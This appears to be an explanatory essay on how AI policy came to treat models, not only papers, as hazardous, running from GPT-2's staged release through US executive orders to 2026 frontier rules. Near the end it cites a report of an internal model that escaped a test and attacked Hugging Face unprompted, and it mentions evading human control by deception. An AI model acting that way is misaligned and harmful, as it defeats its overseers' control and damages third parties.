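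Finally, suppose the government paid for the work. The hazard doesn't change, because a criminal could do the same things with the recipe. But the funding has a large effect on classification. If an intelligence agency commissioned the research, an official could classify the recipe, the score and the flaw list.

The terms of an ordinary research grant may restrict publication even when nothing is classified. An older edition of the export rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), included the example of a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. Publishing without that clearance would not break the export rules, but it could bring administrative, civil or criminal sanctions under other laws. A researcher whose finding falls into none of the five categories may therefore still have agreed not to publish it.

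### Mistakes that follow from swapping the labels

Unclassified information can still be harmful. The flaw list is the item most likely to hurt somebody this week, and it is unclassified only because a private company produced it with its own money. A manager who thinks unclassified files need no special handling might put the list on a drive that every contractor can open.

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that secret information is dangerous. If the training method fails, the recipe can remain a trade secret even though nobody could use it in an attack. Similarly, officials might classify the evaluators' report because it reveals how the government tests models, even if the evaluators concluded that the model is no threat. A journalist who heard only that the report was classified could easily assume the result was frightening.

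Publication ends many legal duties at once, but the information can still be hazardous. Once the company posts the weights and the flaw list, export controls may no longer apply to them, and the company can no longer claim them as trade secrets. It still has to ask who will notice the files and how quickly defenders can act, because a hospital that takes three months to install repairs becomes easier to attack as soon as the files are public.

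Using the export test as a test of danger leads people to treat foreign readers as the only bad actors. Suppose a Danish engineer on a temporary visa wants to study the recipe to protect hospital software. The company's lawyers may have to check whether she needs a licence before anyone explains it to her. Her American colleague can read the recipe and the flaw list without raising any export question, then sell the list to a gang in the same city. The sale could break trade secret or computer crime law, but it would not be an export. Restricting access only by nationality would have kept the recipe from the engineer without preventing her colleague from selling the list.

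## How did "hazardous AI research" come to mean models as well as papers?

AI researchers at first argued mostly about which hazardous research to publish. By 2023 the US government was applying much the same vocabulary to trained models, whether or not anyone had published anything about them. The change came in steps, as people repeatedly took an idea from another field and extended it to cover something new.

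### A question about papers

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold AI findings for security reasons. They pointed out that AI researchers shared nearly everything, from rough designs to source code, and that this also gave criminals better tools. The 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic.

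Some AI researchers were already withholding results. Brundage and colleagues observed that they usually did so to protect intellectual property, for example because they feared a rival would publish the next result first. This motive is close to a trade secret owner's. Protecting the public would be a second reason to withhold results.

They drew on computer security, where disclosure of software flaws is delayed, and on biology, where they thought the debate over gain-of-function research was a good example of how to discuss hazardous research. They also called AI "dual-use", meaning both that it has civilian and military uses and that it can be misused, and applied the term to AI systems as well as to the knowledge of how to design them.

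Most of the 2018 paper's proposals were questions for further study, such as whether some results, for instance on hacking, should go through a risk assessment before publication, and whether researchers could share others only with organisations that had good security and suitable ethical norms. Another proposal was "central access", which is much the same as model access. It was then a possible compromise between publishing and withholding, and is now the usual way to sell the most capable models.

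The paper warned companies not to abuse its idea by using fears of misuse to justify more secrecy than those fears require, for example when the real motive is competitiveness. It said that anyone who adopted new restrictions should state the reasons publicly so that others could evaluate them. It covered only deliberate attacks, leaving out accidents and careless races between developers, but later writers dropped that limit.

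### GPT-2 and the withheld weights

OpenAI put the idea into practice on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text in plausible prose. It had four versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI published the smallest version and a paper on the design and results, but withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the data. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) says the company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news.

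The paper was therefore open from the start, and the hazardous item was a set of files. OpenAI called its policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. The analogy was imperfect because a software maker can use the delay to fix a flaw, while no fix could stop readers from believing a fake review.

OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest on 5 November. Between releases, it had outsiders study the risk. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of ten, and the average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest.

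The company also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, but warned that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. If a shopping site received a million reviews, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the human ones, it would flag 9,500 fake reviews and 49,500 genuine ones. About five in six flagged reviews would therefore be genuine.

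By then two master's students at Brown University had published their own model, the same size as OpenAI's largest version. They released it in August after training it with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, whereas OpenAI had waited several months.

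The replication showed that two skilled students with enough computing power could catch up in six months. It is weaker evidence of what a petty fraudster without their skill or computers could do. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that doesn't show whether the delay prevented any, because nobody knows what would have happened if the company had released everything in February.

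### When does publishing help defenders more?

Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both sides of the GPT-2 argument drew on computer security. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, and published its code, arguing that attackers could build their own anyway and defenders needed to study the threat. For a time, though, researchers had to email the team to get the weights of the larger versions. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said that the models did carry dangers and that these were a reason for openness.

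To test such claims, Shevlane and Dafoe asked how much a publication adds to what attackers and defenders can already do. They considered whether an attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether the attacker could use it after reading it. Suppose 100 gangs want the company's method for finding software flaws. Ten could work it out themselves, and 60 couldn't apply it even after reading the paper. Publication helps only the other 30, who are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability.

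Defenders, too, benefit from the knowledge only if they didn't already have it and can use it. Their benefit also depends on whether a good defence exists, how many people will work on it, and how cheaply it can reach everyone who needs it. Defenders are well placed to deal with software flaws, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. But some viruses have no vaccine. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

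Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. The flaw-finding method might be an exception, because each flaw it finds could be repaired. GPT-2 looks more like the master key, because the weakness was in how people read and no update could remove it.

They rejected a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasoned this way, each could justify releasing anything, so they told researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They did consider the chance that attackers would discover the result on their own, because the higher that chance is, the less publication helps attackers.

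Shevlane and Dafoe's framework treated a paper, its code, its data, the trained model and an easy-to-use tool as things a laboratory could release separately and to different people. They took the idea of an offence-defence balance from the study of weapons and applied it to pieces of knowledge. But they warned that their framework covered only security, and that economic growth, scientific progress and the other benefits of publishing could outweigh a loss of security.

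### Capability research becomes the hazard

In 2023 leading developers began to talk about withholding ordinary advances. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues report two examples in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. Anthropic said it rarely published work on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested to TIME that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end.

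The two had different reasons. Anthropic worried about what Bostrom called development hazard. Hassabis complained in the same interview about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read others' research without contributing any. His complaint was partly commercial and partly a fear of foreign rivals. In March 2023 OpenAI likewise cited both competition and safety as reasons for omitting technical details from its GPT-4 report.

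Wasil and colleagues made the fullest argument for treating capability findings as hazardous. They counted three kinds of risk: misuse, accidents with systems that nobody can control, and competitive pressure that makes developers careless. A finding can add to the last two without teaching anyone to do harm. One of their examples is DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper on how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data, which may have enabled more groups to build powerful models. They also listed the launch of ChatGPT because it appears to have increased hype, so on this view product publicity can be hazardous too.

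Wasil and colleagues put particular weight on the number of developers, since the least cautious one may expose everyone to a risk. Suppose each laboratory has an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing something disastrous. The chance that at least one does so is about 23 per cent with five laboratories and about 64 per cent with 20. Keeping the knowledge among a few groups would reduce the danger, provided those groups are careful. Wasil and colleagues accepted this condition and conceded that concentrating power in a few firms could be undesirable.

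Under one proposal, laboratories would set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards, staffed from their safety and security teams, and complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a paper or sharing a model. They would store withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories, which would presumably let researchers prove later who made a discovery first.

The review board resembles the committees that assessed DURC, but it has no lists, no published definition and no funding agency to approve its plans. A company's board would judge the company's own work against much broader risks. That year, Grinbaum and Adomaitis proposed extending DURC itself to language models, which would at least have kept some link to its definition.

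Wasil and colleagues added that a laboratory can publish a finding later but can't take it back once published. This is a good reason to delay publication when the danger is unclear, but a weaker reason to withhold a finding indefinitely, because defenders who needed it this year can't recover the lost time.

The proposal is also hard to separate from trade secrecy. Wasil and colleagues list a wider gap between the top laboratories and their competitors as a safety benefit, because the leaders could then spend more time on safety. The leaders' shareholders also want a wider gap, which makes the 2018 warning about competitiveness very difficult to apply.

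### The "dual-use foundation model"

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, made AI models themselves a concern of US policy. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally without human labels, with at least tens of billions of weights and a wide range of uses. The model also had to be very good, or easily modified to become so, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

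The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and evading human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

The order's use of "dual-use" combined the term's export-control and biology senses. A non-expert making a pathogen is a standard concern in research ethics, while offensive cyber operations also concern armies. The order drew its reporting powers from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Evading human control fits neither sense well because it needs no hostile user, civilian or military, so by including it the order brought accidents back under a term about use.

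The order had fairly modest consequences. It required companies developing or planning to develop such models to tell the government about the models' training, who possessed the weights and how the companies protected them, and what happened when testers tried to make the models misbehave. It did not ban papers or open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for the time being.

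Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so the order used computing power as a temporary substitute. Reporting began at 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A small model for designing proteins could thus trigger a report with too few weights to meet the definition. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares the order with the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Both set requirements for developers as capability rises, but give little guidance on which customers may have that capability. The paper proposes using the same thresholds to sort access into tiers, which would extend the idea of hazard from models to their users.

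President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Parts of the approach survived. The AI Diffusion Rule and California's SB 53 both used the figure of 10²⁶. Trump's order of June 2026 also covers models based on what they can do, but its thresholds are classified, while the criteria in Biden's order were public.

"Frontier" has since largely replaced "dual-use" as the label. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the safety policies of 12 companies. It begins with thresholds for dangerous capabilities and security for model weights. Some recent policies, including Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), grade models by capability level.

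*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) goes further by setting no fixed threshold for size or computing power. Whether a model counts as frontier AI depends on the tools, permissions and surroundings that people give it, so the same weights might qualify in one setting and not in another. The definition also leaves out military uses, although the paper recognises their risks, and so drops the civil-military sense that Biden's order had built into the term "dual-use foundation model".

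### 722 open papers from a closed model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. As with GPT-2 at first, readers got the papers but not the model, but this time most of the papers were about mathematics rather than how to build an AI system.

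Outsiders can check some of the findings without OpenAI's help because the company also released versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the solved problems had Lean proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing Retraction Watch, a site that tracks corrections in science, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that the withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs.

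Outsiders have much less information for judging the model. OpenAI's staff selected the results they thought most important, and the company released no data on which problems the model had failed to solve, according to Chip's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results. OpenAI estimated the computing power but did not name the model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* cites Scientific American for the claim that OpenAI did not publish the prompts. At least part of one prompt is public, since Zvi quotes a line telling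 the model to solve the problem even if it was "open".

OpenAI's stated reasons don't establish that it thought the proofs harmless and the model too dangerous to share. It said it was publishing the results to "enable further progress in mathematics". Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that the company may also have wanted to impress investors before its planned stock market launch, which is plausible but unproven. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says only that OpenAI has given no release date for the model and is working to release it responsibly, which hints at a safety concern but doesn't identify a danger.

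Another, more ordinary explanation is that the model wasn't finished. OpenAI routinely tries its models on open problems during development. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which the company published in May 2026 and had discovered while evaluating an unreleased model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* covers an earlier case, in which an OpenAI researcher described a model that the company had no plans to release in the coming months.

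OpenAI sometimes gives safety as its reason for withholding a model. A week before the manuscripts appeared, IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) reported that, because of safety concerns, the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that browses the web and uses apps by itself. OpenAI made no comparable statement about the mathematics model, which is weak evidence that danger was not the main reason for keeping it closed.

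The manuscripts show that a company can publish what a model discovers without releasing the model, but not that the findings are always safe to publish. If the reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research are correct, officials think some theorems could do harm on their own. A proof that breaks a widely used code would be hazardous even if the model that wrote it was never released.

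### Should there be one scale of danger?

Critics of the broader usage object that simply calling a model "hazardous" omits the limits that came with the older categories, such as the date set for declassifying a document or the rule that publication usually ends export control.

De Mooy makes a related complaint about the US government's review of frontier models. She accepts that reviewing them before release is reasonable in principle, but asks whether the review will be a governance process, with published thresholds, time limits and accountability, or official discretion that depends on relationships and often on politics. She writes that over the framework's first eight weeks, the government had developed it informally, without published criteria or any legal basis beyond pressure on the companies.

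In *Locked Down*, an essay on governments treating AI as a security matter, Leicht thinks the dangers are real and that tight state control is coming. He expects officials to begin with open-weight models, because anyone can train the safeguards out of them. He then expects them to ask fair questions about all other models, such as whether foreign laboratories could distil a model that is open to all customers, whether a paying customer will find a jailbreak, and whether somebody could steal the weights from a poorly guarded data centre. Developers can only reply that these things are unlikely or would take time, which won't satisfy an intelligence official. Leicht fears that control will end up with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He wants to divide it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and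 outside bodies.

Supporters of a single scale can reply that the older categories assume separate objects, such as a physicist's paper, a machine tool and a bomb, which different laws can cover. A single general-purpose model may explain a software flaw, write the program that exploits it and, if its operator has given it the right tools, carry out the attack. Leicht points to the internal OpenAI model that broke out of a test in 2026 and, without instructions to do so, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rules about who may read a paper or receive an export barely apply to such an event. It seems more sensible to assess how capable a model is and require stronger precautions for more capable ones.

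Anthropic proposed a version of this in June 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would address biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up or amplify risks. Including automated research extends "hazardous AI research" to research done by AI systems, as well as research about AI.

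The case for grading models is strong, since the weights don't change when a user switches from asking questions to launching attacks. But "one scale" is misleading, because a model can be excellent at finding software flaws and mediocre at biology. A developer needs a separate test for each danger, and a single label would hide the difference. The tests are also immature. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares the state of AI safety to aviation in the 1920s and says there is little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as safe. A regulator can still order precautions on uncertain evidence, as long as it doesn't present the grade as a measurement.

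The critics' claim about secrecy is only partly right. Companies withheld AI findings for commercial reasons before hazard became a common justification, as Brundage and colleagues recorded, and nobody can say how much of today's secrecy would end if people stopped using the word "hazard". Concern about dangerous models has also led to disclosure. Biden's order required reports to the government, and California makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. Anthropic's proposal would have companies publish safety reports and would let independent evaluators say publicly whether they agreed. The critics' best example is the White House framework, which officials have apparently kept from the public without classifying it, so the limits on classification did not apply.

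Their objection is strongest when somebody uses a model's grade to justify withholding other things. If a model is very good at attacking computers, its developer has a reason to guard the weights and screen customers. The same grade is not a reason to withhold a mathematical proof, a paper on cheaper training or the rate at which the developer's safeguards fail. For each of those, somebody would still have to ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe did in 2020, who could use it, what they could already do without it, and whether defenders would gain more.
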